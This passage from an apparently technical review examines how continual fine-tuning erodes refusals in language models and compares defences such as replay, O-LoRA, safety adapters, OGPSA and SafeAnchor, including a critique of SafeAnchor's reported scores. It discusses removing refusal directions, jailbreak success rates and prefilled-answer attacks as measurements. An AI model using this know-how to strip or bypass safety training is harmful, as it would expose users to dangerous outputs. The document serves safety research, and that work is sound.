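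This makes sense because the cosine only compares refusal directions, which describe how the model's activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts. Training can change how large that difference must be before the model refuses, without changing the direction. Base Mistral has a working refusal direction and still fulfills half of the HarmBench requests, so keeping the direction intact doesn't guarantee safety.

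Drift still separates plain tuning from DER, as Du and colleagues would expect. On both models, plain tuning moved the direction and raised the ASR, and DER did neither. But drift is a less reliable sign of lost safety when training adds new refusals, because they can turn the direction while making the model safer. A provider could reasonably treat drift as a reason to run a proper safety test, but not as a replacement for one.

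Surprisingly, removing the direction eliminated 69% of refusals in base Llama but only 6% in Llama after ER. After the first task, removal already eliminated only 3%. Llama had learned to refuse in a way that mostly didn't depend on the extracted direction, and repeated seeds gave the same result. The effect was weaker in Mistral and Gemma.

Mistral's share under plain tuning is negative because refusals rose when the direction was removed. That model refused only about 9 of the 60 prompts, so the rise is a few prompts.

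Ruellan and Benavides-Prado don't claim that ER spread refusal over many directions, because another layer or another single direction might explain their result. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different kinds of refusal have different directions but share a large common part, and that removing this part suppressed refusals of all kinds. If that also held for the ER model, removing a direction extracted from a wider mix of prompts should suppress many more of its refusals. The choice of harmless prompts may also matter. Arditi and colleagues used ordinary harmless instructions, while the harmless set here was XSTest, whose prompts only sound risky. After ER, Llama refused a quarter of those, so the comparison was no longer cleanly between refused and answered prompts.

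### Longer sequences and real attacks

The step counts imply that a model trains on each stored example three times per task, which makes nine times over three tasks and 24 over eight, the length of TRACE. If over-refusal grows with repetition, ER could look much worse after eight tasks than after three, and DER might be the only one of the three methods that stays stable. Llama's ASR under plain tuning was also still rising at the third task. The study didn't test longer sequences, and its largest model has 9 billion parameters, so its results don't show how reasoning models or much larger ones would behave.

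The study also tests only two loss coefficients, $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, a gap that would be easy to fill. On Mistral, $\beta = 0$ gives 46.7% ASR with moderate over-refusal, and $\beta = 1$ gives 7.1% with severe over-refusal. A provider would probably want something in between. A run with $\beta = 0.1$ or $0.2$ might get most of the safety with much less over-refusal, or it might show that the two can't be separated. The study also keeps the buffer size at 500, and other sizes would be just as easy to test.

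All the rates depend on automated judges whose errors on these models are unknown. This matters little for a gap as large as 69.6% against 1.0%, but more for the ASR after plain tuning, where judges are most likely to misclassify a model's odd or broken answers.

The harmful requests are also fixed and plain, with no attempts to get around the refusals. Stored refusals may teach only the shallow kind of alignment that Qi and colleagues described. An ER model with an ASR of 1.0% could still continue a harmful answer if an attacker wrote its first words. Qi and colleagues' test with such openings would show whether replay had restored anything deeper.

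## O-LoRA: adapters that keep tasks apart but do not look at safety

Replay works only if the provider has stored refusals to train on. Orthogonal-subspace adapters need no stored examples. They limit forgetting by keeping each new task's changes perpendicular to those of earlier tasks. *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard version, O-LoRA (orthogonal low-rank adaptation). Models trained with O-LoRA forget earlier tasks much less than models trained with plain LoRA. But when another team measured safety after three ordinary tasks, the O-LoRA model had lost almost as much of it as the plain LoRA model.

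### One adapter per task

For each task $t$, O-LoRA adds a new adapter $B_tA_t$ and freezes all the earlier ones. The new task can move the layer's output only along the columns of $B_t$, and O-LoRA wants these perpendicular to the columns of every earlier adapter:

$$B_i^\top B_t = 0 \quad \text{for all } i < t$$

Each entry of $B_i^\top B_t$ is the dot product of one old column and one new column. O-LoRA doesn't enforce the constraint exactly. It adds a penalty to the task loss:

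$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \|B_i^\top B_t\|_F^2$$

The penalty is the sum of the squared dot products, so it is zero only when every old column is perpendicular to every new one. (The original paper swaps the letters $A$ and $B$.) Wang, Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for every task in sequences of five. For sequences of 15, they used values between 0.02 and 5, depending on the task and the order. A provider would normally have to test on the earlier tasks to choose such values, but it may no longer have their data.

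### Why an adapter can stand in for stored gradients

O-LoRA builds on orthogonal gradient descent, a method from 2020 that stores the gradients of earlier examples and keeps each new update perpendicular to them. This is impractical for a large model because the method stores many gradients, and a single gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

An adapter holds much of the same information in a far smaller space. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the old task's loss with respect to the layer's output on some old example $x$. When a new adapter changes that output by $B_tA_tx$, the old loss changes by approximately

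$$\Delta \ell \approx \delta^\top B_t A_t x$$

This is zero if $\delta$ is a linear combination of the columns of $B_i$, since $B_t$ is perpendicular to all of them. $\delta$ should be roughly such a combination, because the gradient of the old loss with respect to $B_i$ is $\delta\,(A_ix)^\top$, so every step of plain gradient descent adds multiples of $\delta$ to the columns of $B_i$. The columns start at zero, so they end up as combinations of the $\delta$ vectors that the old task produced. Each $\delta$ is only approximately a combination of the columns, because $B_i$ has few columns and common optimizers rescale each step.

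Wang, Chen and colleagues offer some support for this hypothesis. Loss on old examples stayed lower with their penalty than in the same training without it. The rank also made little difference. On T5-base, a small Google model, average accuracy was 73.0% with rank 2 and 74.2% with rank 16, so a few directions seem to capture most of what a task requires.

### What the penalty adds to task scores

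The main experiments trained T5-large in sequence on either five text-classification tasks or 15 tasks of mixed types. The table gives average accuracy after the last task.

| Training | 5 tasks | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter for the whole sequence | 43.7 | 1.6 |
| New adapter per task, no penalty | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| All tasks at once | 80.0 | 76.5 |

The penalty adds 8 to 9 points. Most of the gain over a single adapter comes from freezing the old adapters and starting a new one. The paper's text reports an improvement of over 24% on the previous best method, LFPT5, but its table shows 75.8 for O-LoRA and 72.7 for LFPT5 on the five tasks.

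O-LoRA also does well on the harder TRACE tasks. In *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models*, Llama-2-7B-Chat trained with O-LoRA reached an average of 41.0 after all eight tasks, with forgetting of about 8 points. In TRACE's own experiments, plain LoRA ended at 12.7 on the same model. The two results come from different teams, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide.

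General ability is another matter, and it gives a first hint of the problem with safety. Wang, Chen and colleagues tuned LLaMA-7B on the Alpaca instruction data and then on the five classification tasks. Its score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 37.5 to 33.6 with O-LoRA and to 23.3 with a single adapter, where guessing gives 25. O-LoRA seemed to protect what the model already knew. The longer and more varied TRACE tasks gave a worse result:

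| Llama-2-7B-Chat | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | TyDiQA | BoolQ | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.1 | 26.5 | 40.1 | 23.5 | 70.5 | 75.4 |
| O-LoRA after eight tasks | 32.9 | 13.4 | 35.1 | 19.5 | 56.9 | 72.9 |

O-LoRA lost an average of 8.6 points on the six tests. Plain LoRA lost 7.0 points on the same tests in Wang and colleagues' experiments on TRACE. So O-LoRA forgot far less of the eight tasks than plain LoRA did, but it lost at least as much of the model's earlier general ability.

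### Why the penalty leaves refusals exposed

The sum in the penalty starts at $i = 1$, the first customer task. The developer's alignment came earlier and has no adapter. It is part of the original weights $W_0$, which do not appear in the penalty.

For the first task, the sum is empty, so O-LoRA is ordinary LoRA. This matters because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that the first task can do the most harm.

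The penalty rules out very few directions for later tasks. Eight adapters of rank 16 span at most 128 dimensions, while a layer's output may have 4,096. The next task can still use the other 97% of the space, including almost any direction that refusals depend on.

In this invented example, a layer has three outputs. The first customer task used the direction $B_1 = (1, 0, 0)$. The safety direction is $(0, 1, 0)$, and the model refuses a request when the second output is at least 1.5. After the first task, the layer outputs $(1, 2, 1)$ for a harmful request, so the model refuses.

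The second task then learns $B_2 = (0, -0.6, 0.8)$. Its overlap with the first task is

$$B_1^\top B_2 = 1 \cdot 0 + 0 \cdot (-0.6) + 0 \cdot 0.8 = 0$$

The penalty is zero, and by O-LoRA's standard this is a perfect update. Suppose that $A_2x = 2$ for the harmful request. The new output is

$$(1, 2, 1) + 2 \cdot (0, -0.6, 0.8) = (1,\ 0.8,\ 2.6)$$

The first output hasn't changed, so the first task is unaffected. The second output has dropped from 2 to 0.8, and the model now answers the harmful request.

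If alignment had produced an adapter with the column $B_0 = (0, 1, 0)$, the overlap $B_0^\top B_2$ would be −0.6. The penalty would be $0.36\lambda$, and training would push $B_2$ toward $(0, 0, 1)$, which is perpendicular to both $B_0$ and $B_1$. O-LoRA's penalty can therefore protect safety if someone supplies the safety direction.

### Safety after three domains

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compared O-LoRA and other baselines with their own method, which projects task updates away from measured safety directions. They tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical questions, then legal reasoning, then code, with 5,000 examples each. Their safety score averages the share of harmful requests the model refuses, its score on a truthfulness test, and its freedom from social bias.

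| After three domains | Safety | Domain score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 91.4 | 38.2 | 46.1 |
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 | 44.8 |
| O-LoRA | 48.7 | 60.1 | 45.0 |

Plain LoRA lost 47.8 points of safety. O-LoRA lost about 5 points fewer, but scored 2.6 points lower on the domains. The safety difference is probably real, since each figure is a mean over five runs with a standard deviation of about 2. It is small, though, even over only the domains where O-LoRA's penalty was active. The two methods are identical on the first domain, the medical data, so O-LoRA's safety score after it should have been about the same as plain LoRA's 78.3. Over the next two domains, plain LoRA lost a further 35 points and O-LoRA about 30.

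Those 5 points may come from the penalty restricting the new adapter's update in general, rather than from any particular protection of safety. A model that learns a little less of the new task usually also loses a little less of everything else. The lower domain score fits this explanation.

The score of 48.7 combines refusals with truthfulness and bias, so it is not a refusal rate. It also includes no harmless requests, so it would not reveal over-refusal. Guo and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct, but their main results for that model do not include O-LoRA. The evidence on O-LoRA's safety therefore comes from one 2023 model and one team, which tested O-LoRA as a competing method.

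### What the successors measure

The O-LoRA paper reports task accuracy and MMLU but does not test safety or instruction following. Later methods that build on O-LoRA have mostly reported only task scores.

Cao and Wu (2025), in *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning*, changed the form of the update. Their method, OLieRA, multiplies each weight by a factor instead of adding a correction to it:

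$$W \odot \exp(BA)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Matrices without zero entries form a Lie group under this operation, roughly a smooth space in which every change can be undone. Cao and Wu argue that multiplying preserves the structure of the pretrained weights better than adding. Their penalty still compares task updates only with one another, so it does not specifically protect alignment. It also pulls the weights away from their original values. The penalty tries to bring products of the factors $\exp(BA)$ to zero, but the factors are always positive, so the products can never reach zero and shrink only as the factors do.

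The OLieRA paper measures average accuracy. OLieRA scored 79.6 on the five classification tasks, compared with 75.8 for O-LoRA and 80.0 for training on all five at once.

Later work is similar. *CRAFT* (2026) and *Sparse Subspace-to-Expert Sharing for Task-Agnostic Continual Learning* (2026) compare with O-LoRA on the TRACE tasks, using overall performance and backward transfer (BWT). *CoDe-LoRA* (October 2026) uses average performance and BWT as its two primary metrics. Neither measure covers refusals, and the papers don't all compute BWT in the same way. *CRAFT* counts forgetting as positive and ignores any task that improved, so the invented score matrix used earlier to explain BWT would give +11 instead of −16.5.

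*Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* comes closest to testing the base model's behavior. None of its six general tests (listed in the table above) measures instruction following, although the paper names it as one of the abilities they check. The method adds a small learned gate that scales each adapter according to the input, so that a new adapter contributes little on inputs from old tasks. With the gate, O-LoRA's score on TRACE rose from 41.0 to 48.1, and its loss of general ability shrank from 8.6 points to 5.9.

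A gate is promising for safety because an adapter that shuts off on harmful requests can't change the response to them. But the gate learns from the earlier tasks' data which inputs to protect, and ordinary tasks contain no harmful requests.

### Safety as a separate adapter

The missing $B_0$ in the three-dimensional example suggests putting safety into an adapter of its own. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did the first half of this in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They trained LoRA adapters for three chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses and no general data at all. (A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals.)

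Training an adapter on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak prompts from 18.3% to 0.45% and lowered MMLU only from 54.5 to 53.5. Updating all the weights on the same data reduced the success rate to 0.05%, but MMLU fell to 9.3 and the resulting models often refused harmless requests. The adapter lowered MMLU more on Mistral-7B than on Llama, from 56.8 to 53.4.

To explain the difference, Mou and colleagues compared the main input directions of each update with those of the original weights. On a scale where 0 means perpendicular, the largest overlap was typically below 0.1 for the safety adapter and above 0.4 for full tuning. The adapter's overlap was low even though no penalty enforced this. That is less surprising than it sounds, because the comparison covered only the eight strongest directions on each side, and random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions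 are nearly perpendicular. The high overlap of full tuning is more informative. Adapters trained on finance and code overlapped more with the original weights than the safety adapter did, and they did more damage to general ability.

The team also trained adapters in three rounds, each on a new group of jailbreak types. On SaladBench, another set of harmful prompts, the attack success rate against Llama fell from 24.6% to 10.7%, 3.0% and 0.4% after successive rounds, while its MMLU score stayed within a point of its starting value. The tables don't include an over-refusal rate.

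All three rounds trained safety, so the experiment doesn't show whether what the safety adapter learned would survive training on a customer's task. One could test this by freezing the safety adapter as $B_0$ and starting O-LoRA's sum at $i = 0$. This would protect only what that adapter learned, and the refusals already in $W_0$ would remain as exposed as before. It should help most with models like Mistral, whose original alignment is weak.

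### Protecting general ability during safety training

A provider can also use projection to protect a model's other skills while repairing its safety after a customer's update. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed OGPSA (orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment) for this kind of problem in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. They tested it on ordinary safety training, without customer tasks before it.

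OGPSA computes gradients on small sets of general examples, one set for each ability that it should preserve. It turns these gradients into perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix $U$, and removes their components from each safety gradient:

$$\tilde{g} = g_{\text{safe}} - UU^\top g_{\text{safe}}$$

The step then leaves the losses on the general examples unchanged, to a first approximation. A-GEM projects only when two gradients conflict, whereas OGPSA always projects, even when the unprojected safety step would have improved general ability.

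The table shows results after two stages of safety training, first on example responses and then on preferences between pairs of responses. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B: before / standard / OGPSA | Qwen2.5-7B: before / standard / OGPSA |
|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (safety) | 56.6 / 99.9 / 94.5 | 44.8 / 95.5 / 97.1 |
| WildChat (safety) | 15.8 / 59.4 / 45.8 | 16.0 / 65.8 / 63.6 |
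| IFEval (instruction following) | 67.3 / 43.3 / 57.7 | 64.3 / 51.9 / 64.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.9 / 0.3 / 3.3 | 3.3 / 0.5 / 3.0 |

Standard safety training made both models considerably worse at following instructions. OGPSA recovered nearly all of that ability on Qwen, with little change in safety. On Llama, it recovered about 60% but lost nearly 14 points on WildChat.

The headline figure is less reliable. Sun and colleagues report an "average gain" of 33.0% on Llama with OGPSA, against 19.7% without it. This is the mean relative change over ten tests, so a test with a very low starting score can change the average a lot. Without the 3-point difference on SimpleQA, OGPSA would have the lower average. Sun and colleagues warn readers to consult the individual scores.

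OGPSA adds a moderate amount of training time. One training run took 1 hour 49 minutes normally, 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA, and 4 hours 5 minutes with 10,000 general examples mixed in instead.

Two of their ablations, run on Qwen with preference training alone, are directly relevant to O-LoRA. The first varied the reference examples. The SimpleQA score was 1.9 with examples of helpful answers only, barely above the 1.6 of standard training, and 3.2 with examples about truthfulness. The projection preserved an ability well only when the reference data covered it. The second varied how often the method recomputed its directions. The SimpleQA score was 3.4 when it recomputed them every five steps, 2.9 when it did so every ten, and 1.5 when it never did, which was no better than using no projection. The directions become outdated as the weights change, but O-LoRA records each task's directions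 once, at the end of that task, and keeps them for the rest of the sequence.

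## SafeAnchor: projecting task updates away from safety directions

O-LoRA does not protect refusals because it keeps no record of the directions they depend on. SafeAnchor (Guo et al., April 2026) adds this record. It estimates which changes to the adapter would affect the model's safe answers and removes most of those changes from every training step. After each task, it runs a safety test and briefly retrains the model if the result has dropped too far.

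The SafeAnchor paper reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat kept 93% of its original safety score after training on medicine, law and code with SafeAnchor, compared with 48% with plain LoRA. The ranking of the methods may well be right, but the scores are harder to trust because the base model's score of 91.4 seems too high given published results for that model.

### Finding the safety directions

The provider first collects 500 examples from BeaverTails. Some pair a harmful request with a refusal, and others pair a harmless request with a helpful answer. For the adapter on each weight matrix, SafeAnchor joins the 131,072 entries of $A$ and $B$ into one long vector. For each stored example $n$ it computes $s_n$, the gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to the stored answer. It then averages the products of these gradients with themselves:

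$$F = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{n=1}^{500} s_n s_n^\top$$

This is the Fisher information matrix that EWC also uses, but EWC keeps only the diagonal, which measures the importance of each weight separately. The full matrix also captures which combinations of weights matter. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the space of adapter parameters, and each eigenvalue is the average squared slope along that direction. A small move along a direction with a large eigenvalue changes the probability of the safe answers a lot.

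SafeAnchor keeps enough of the leading eigenvectors for their eigenvalues to add up to 90% of the total, and calls their span the safety subspace. This took about 8 of the 131,072 directions per matrix. When Guo and colleagues used a random subset of training data instead of safety examples, the eigenvalues were nearly equal. They conclude that safety occupies a small part of the parameter space. Another explanation is that refusals are worded similarly, so their gradients point the same way. Running the analysis on 500 examples of other repetitive text would show how much of the concentration is due to safety.

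*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) provides independent support for the general idea. It found that the gradients of safety examples lie in a low-rank subspace, while those of ordinary tasks spread over many more directions. The two kinds of gradient also tend to conflict, which would explain why harmless training data damages refusals.

Even with the 10% cutoff, about a third of the length of a safety gradient lies outside the protected directions on average, since the square root of 0.1 is 0.32.

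### One projection with numbers

During training, SafeAnchor splits each task gradient $g$ into a part inside the safety subspace and a part perpendicular to it. Let the columns of $V$ be the kept eigenvectors. The gradient that reaches the optimizer is

$$\hat{g} = (g - VV^\top g) + \alpha\, VV^\top g, \qquad \alpha = \max\big(0,\ 1 - \lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(F)\big)$$

The bracketed term is the part of the task update perpendicular to the safety directions. The relaxation coefficient $\alpha$ restores some of the rest, so that a task can still use directions it shares with safety. The value of $\alpha$ depends on the trace of $F$ (the sum of its eigenvalues) and on a constant $\lambda$, which Guo and colleagues set to 0.5.

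Suppose an adapter has three parameters and there are only two stored safety examples, with gradients $s_1 = (0.84, 1.12, 0)$ and $s_2 = (0, 0, 0.2)$. The nonzero eigenvalues of $F$ are half the squared lengths of these gradients, 0.98 and 0.02. The direction of $s_1$ accounts for 98% of their sum, so SafeAnchor keeps only that direction, $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$.

Now suppose the medical task produces the gradient $g = (2, 1, 3)$. Its dot product with $v$ is $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, so the part inside the safety subspace is $2v = (1.2, 1.6, 0)$. Strict projection removes all of it:

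$$(2, 1, 3) - (1.2, 1.6, 0) = (0.8, -0.6, 3)$$

The trace is 1.0, so $\alpha = 1 - 0.5 \times 1.0 = 0.5$, and half of the removed part returns:

$$\hat{g} = (0.8, -0.6, 3) + 0.5 \times (1.2, 1.6, 0) = (1.4, 0.2, 3)$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, the log-probabilities of the two safe answers change as follows:

| Step | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No projection | −0.28 | −0.06 |
| Strict projection | 0 | −0.06 |
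| Relaxed projection | −0.14 | −0.06 |

The loss on answer 2 is the same every time because its direction fell below the cutoff. Each loss is small, but the losses could add up over thousands of steps.

The relaxation rule shares a weakness with EWC. If the model already gives the stored answers confidently, the trace is small and $\alpha$ is close to 1, which nearly switches the projection off. The paper reports neither the traces nor the values of $\alpha$, so it is unclear whether this happened.

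The optimizer can also undo part of the projection. The published algorithm moves the parameters along the projected gradient, but the experiments used AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step separately. AdamW's first step moves every parameter by about the same amount. In the example, that would turn the strict gradient $(0.8, -0.6, 3)$ into the direction $(1, -1, 1)$, which is no longer perpendicular to $v$. Projecting the optimizer's final step instead of the gradient would fix this.

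### The anchor loss, the updated subspace and the safety probe

SafeAnchor also adds an anchor loss to the task loss. For each stored safety prompt, this loss measures the KL divergence between the output probabilities of the model before the current task and those of the model being trained. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The anchor loss has a weight of 0.1, and SafeAnchor does not project its gradient because projection would remove most of it.

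This is a form of distillation on stored examples, similar to the DER runs of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado. Those runs always used the base model as the teacher, while SafeAnchor uses the model from the end of the previous task. If the model becomes slightly less safe during the medical task, that less safe model becomes the teacher for the legal task, so small losses can build up.

After each task, SafeAnchor recomputes the Fisher matrix, puts the old and new eigenvectors side by side, and uses a singular value decomposition to compress them into one set. Guo and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.91 between old directions and their replacements after the medical task. For a pair with that similarity, the decomposition keeps one direction halfway between the two, which captures 95.5% of their combined variance, and drops the difference. This keeps the number of protected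 directions at about 8, but information from the original aligned model gradually fades.

Updating the safety subspace probably matters most after the first task. $B$ starts at zero, which makes the gradient for $A$ zero, so the first safety subspace contains no directions in $A$. Training can then change $A$ freely during the medical task, and those changes affect refusals once $B$ is nonzero.

It's also unclear how the old directions carry over, since the algorithm starts a new adapter for each task. The gradient for $B$ depends on the random starting values of $A$, so a direction found in one adapter would correspond to a different change to the model in another. Successive subspaces are highly similar, which suggests that Guo and colleagues reused the same starting values or kept training one adapter.

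The last component, the safety probe, runs after each task. The model answers 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench, and Llama Guard classifies each answer as safe or unsafe. If the refusal rate is below 95% of its original value, the model trains for 200 more steps on a mix of safety examples and current task data. This extra training can be repeated at most once, for another 200 steps.

The probe triggered a repair only three times in five runs of three tasks each, once after law and twice after code. Each repair raised the probe score by 2 to 3 points within the first 200 steps. Doubling the steps to 400 added only 0.2 points and lowered domain-task scores by another 0.4.

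*HarmBench* (2024) provides 100 validation behaviors and reserves the others for final evaluation, so at least half of the probe's 200 prompts must come from the test set. This overlap can't have mattered much, because the probe is used only to decide when to retrain, not as training data.

The judge, Llama Guard, is a larger concern. Guo and colleagues report that it had an F1 score of 92.1% on their probe, but in the HarmBench tests it agreed with human labels only 66.9% of the time. Those tests used answers to deliberate attacks, which are harder to label.

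### Safety after each domain

The main sequence, also used in the O-LoRA comparison, trains Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code for three epochs each. An appendix adds finance and general science. The table gives a safety score that combines refusals, truthfulness and bias.

| After | Plain LoRA | Safety interleaving | SafeGrad | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
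| Medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 76.2 | 87.1 |
| Code | 43.6 | 64.8 | 67.4 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 60.5 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 54.3 | 81.6 |

Under plain LoRA, the safety score fell by 13.1 points on the first task, 16.8 on the second and 17.9 on the third. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, by contrast, found that the first task caused most of the loss. With SafeAnchor, the score fell by 1.6 to 2.7 points per task, with no sign of the decline speeding up or leveling off. If that rate continued, the score would be about 72 after ten tasks.

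The order of the first three tasks made little difference. Across all six orders, SafeAnchor finished between 83.9 and 85.2, and plain LoRA between 40.5 and 44.9. In Guo and colleagues' results, SafeAnchor did best on the two orders ending in code and worst on the two ending in medicine, although they write that orders ending in code tend to finish slightly lower.

Models trained with SafeAnchor did almost as well on the domain tasks as those trained with plain LoRA. The domain score, which combines tests of medicine, law and code, rose from 38.2 to 62.7 under plain LoRA and to 61.4 under SafeAnchor, so SafeAnchor kept 95% of the gain. On Mistral-7B-Instruct the gap was 1.5 points. After five tasks SafeAnchor scored slightly higher, 58.9 against 57.8, though the difference could be noise.

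For each method, the appendix lists the same domain score after medicine, after law and after code. A model trained only on medicine should not score exactly the same as one trained on all three, so these are probably copies of the final result and don't show when the loss in domain performance appears.

SafeAnchor takes about 1.3 times as long as plain LoRA. One run through the three tasks took 7 hours 47 minutes on two A100 GPUs. Computing the Fisher matrix took about 12 minutes per task, and the projection made each training step 18% slower.

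### How the other methods compare

The first three tasks allow a wider comparison. Each cell gives the safety score, then the domain score.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 91.4 / 38.2 | 88.7 / 40.5 |
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 / 62.7 | 39.2 / 65.3 |
| O-LoRA | 48.7 / 60.1 | – |
| EWC | 52.1 / 59.4 | 48.8 / 62.1 |
| Vaccine | 58.9 / 58.6 | – |
| Safe LoRA | 61.3 / 57.8 | 57.6 / 60.4 |
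| Safety interleaving | 64.8 / 60.9 | 61.2 / 63.1 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 / 59.2 | 63.8 / 61.7 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 / 61.4 | 82.6 / 63.8 |

SafeGrad is the method most similar to SafeAnchor. According to *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), SafeGrad computes a task gradient and a safety gradient at each step. The safety gradient comes from a KL loss that pulls the model toward the original aligned model. SafeGrad corrects conflicts between the two gradients as A-GEM does, but then also adds the safety gradient to the update.

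SafeGrad therefore protects one direction at a time, estimated from a small batch, while SafeAnchor protects about eight directions estimated from all 500 examples. A small batch may miss the kinds of refusal that the current step is damaging, which would explain a gap in SafeAnchor's favor. But the gap also depends on how strongly SafeGrad weights its safety gradient, and Guo and colleagues don't give that value. They list all of SafeAnchor's settings and vary several of them, but don't do a similar search for the baselines.

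This test was fairer to Safe LoRA than the one in the study by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, because each edit was made before training on the next task. Safe LoRA still lost 30 points of safety on Llama and had the lowest domain score of any tuned model. Vaccine, which trains the model before the first task to resist later disturbance, did no better.

Safety interleaving mixes BeaverTails safety examples into each task's data, where they make up 10% of the training set. Its result is surprising because similar mixtures worked far better in other studies. For example, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's plain replay used a similar share of stored examples and reduced the attack success rate to about 1% on both main models.

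The stored answers may explain part of this, because BeaverTails contains harmful answers as well as safe ones, and Guo and colleagues don't describe how they chose the examples for interleaving. The score may explain more, because replayed refusals wouldn't prevent a drop in truthfulness or a rise in bias.

The most important missing baseline is DER. It did best in the one-update comparison by Alssum and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues cite.

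### Which part does the work

Guo and colleagues added the components one at a time on Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Configuration | Safety | Domain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Safety subspace computed but not used | 44.2 | 62.5 |
| With strict projection | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| With relaxed projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| With anchor loss | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| With probe and repair (full method) | 85.2 | 61.4 |
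| Full method, subspace never updated | 80.1 | 61.0 |

Computing the subspace without using it can't change the training, so the 0.6-point difference in the second row is noise between runs. Strict projection then adds 35 points, by far the largest step. The relaxation recovers 2.5 of the 4.4 domain points lost under strict projection.

The relaxation also raised the safety score by 2.8 points, which is odd because it deliberately lets back in some of the changes that affect safe answers most. Perhaps some task gradients happened to reinforce safe behavior, and strict projection removed their helpful effects along with the harmful ones. The paper doesn't discuss this.

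The table may understate the effect of the anchor loss, which added only 1.3 points after the projection had already prevented most of the damage. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept Llama-3-8B close to its original attack success rate without projection by matching the base model's logits on 500 stored examples. A run with the anchor loss alone would show whether SafeAnchor needs the projection. If it doesn't, a provider could skip the Fisher computation and avoid much of the extra training time.

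The probe's reported gain of 1.5 points is consistent with the repair figures, since three repairs of about 2.7 points each, averaged over five runs, should add about 1.6.

Never updating the subspace lowered the score by 5.1 points. Sun and colleagues also found that projection fails when its directions become outdated. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* calls for an accurate estimate of the safety direction at every step, while SafeAnchor updates its estimate once per task. More frequent updates might reduce the remaining loss of about 2 points per task.

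The method does not seem sensitive to the number of stored safety examples. With 100 instead of 500, the final score was still 83.1.

### What a base score of 91.4 requires

The safety score is the average of three percentages:

$$\text{Safety} = \frac{\text{HarmBench refusal rate} + \text{TruthfulQA} + (100 - \text{BBQ bias})}{3}$$

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common false beliefs, and BBQ tests for social stereotypes. The paper doesn't report the three parts separately, but the base score of 91.4 is their average, so they must total 274.2. Even if Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every harmful request and showed no bias, its TruthfulQA score would have to be at least 74.2.

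Published results are much lower. Mintlify's *Model Details*, a copy of Meta's model card, lists 57.04 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is the percentage of answers that are both truthful and informative. A score for truthfulness alone would be higher, and Guo and colleagues don't specify which they used. But 74 is hard to reach. In *Truth Forest* (2023), a method built specifically to make models more truthful raised Llama-2-7B from 40.8% to 74.5%.

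Using the model card's figure of 57.0, the untuned model's safety score can be at most (100 + 57.0 + 100) / 3 = 85.7. That is 5.7 points below the reported base score and half a point above the score SafeAnchor reportedly has after three tasks.

The Mistral result has a similar problem. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured an attack success rate of 52.1% on HarmBench for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 before any tuning. If the model refused the other 47.9%, its safety score could not exceed 82.6, even with perfect truthfulness and no bias. Guo and colleagues report 88.7. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Guo and colleagues don't name their version of Mistral and used a different selection of prompts. To score 88.7, though, their model would still need to refuse at least 66% of the harmful requests.

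The low scores are also hard to explain. Plain LoRA lowered Llama's safety score by 47.8 points over three tasks, so the score's three parts lost 143.4 points in total. In a separate test with adversarial attacks, the same tuned model still refused 31.2% of harmful prompts, and it should refuse at least that many without an attack. Refusals can therefore account for at most about 69 of the lost points. Truthfulness and freedom from bias would have to account for the other 75 or so, yet the model's MMLU score fell by only 1.3.

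After five tasks the score was 24.9, so its three components totaled 74.7. Guo and colleagues attribute the slower decline at this stage to a refusal rate close to its floor of about 20%. If the model refused 20% and matched the pretrained Llama-2-7B's TruthfulQA score of 33.3 on the model card, its BBQ bias would be nearly 79%, which is extreme.

Guo and colleagues may have reported a plain refusal rate as the combined score. A refusal rate could easily fall from 91 to 25, and they treat the score as a refusal rate when they discuss the floor. They also compute the probe's trigger as 95% of 91.4, or 86.8, although the method defines the trigger by the refusal rate on the probe.

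The probe results can't be on the same scale as the final scores, though. After the code task, the two repaired runs averaged 89.0 on the probe. If that were their final safety score, the other three runs would have to average 82.7 for the overall mean to be 85.2. They would then have been below the trigger, and SafeAnchor would have repaired them too.

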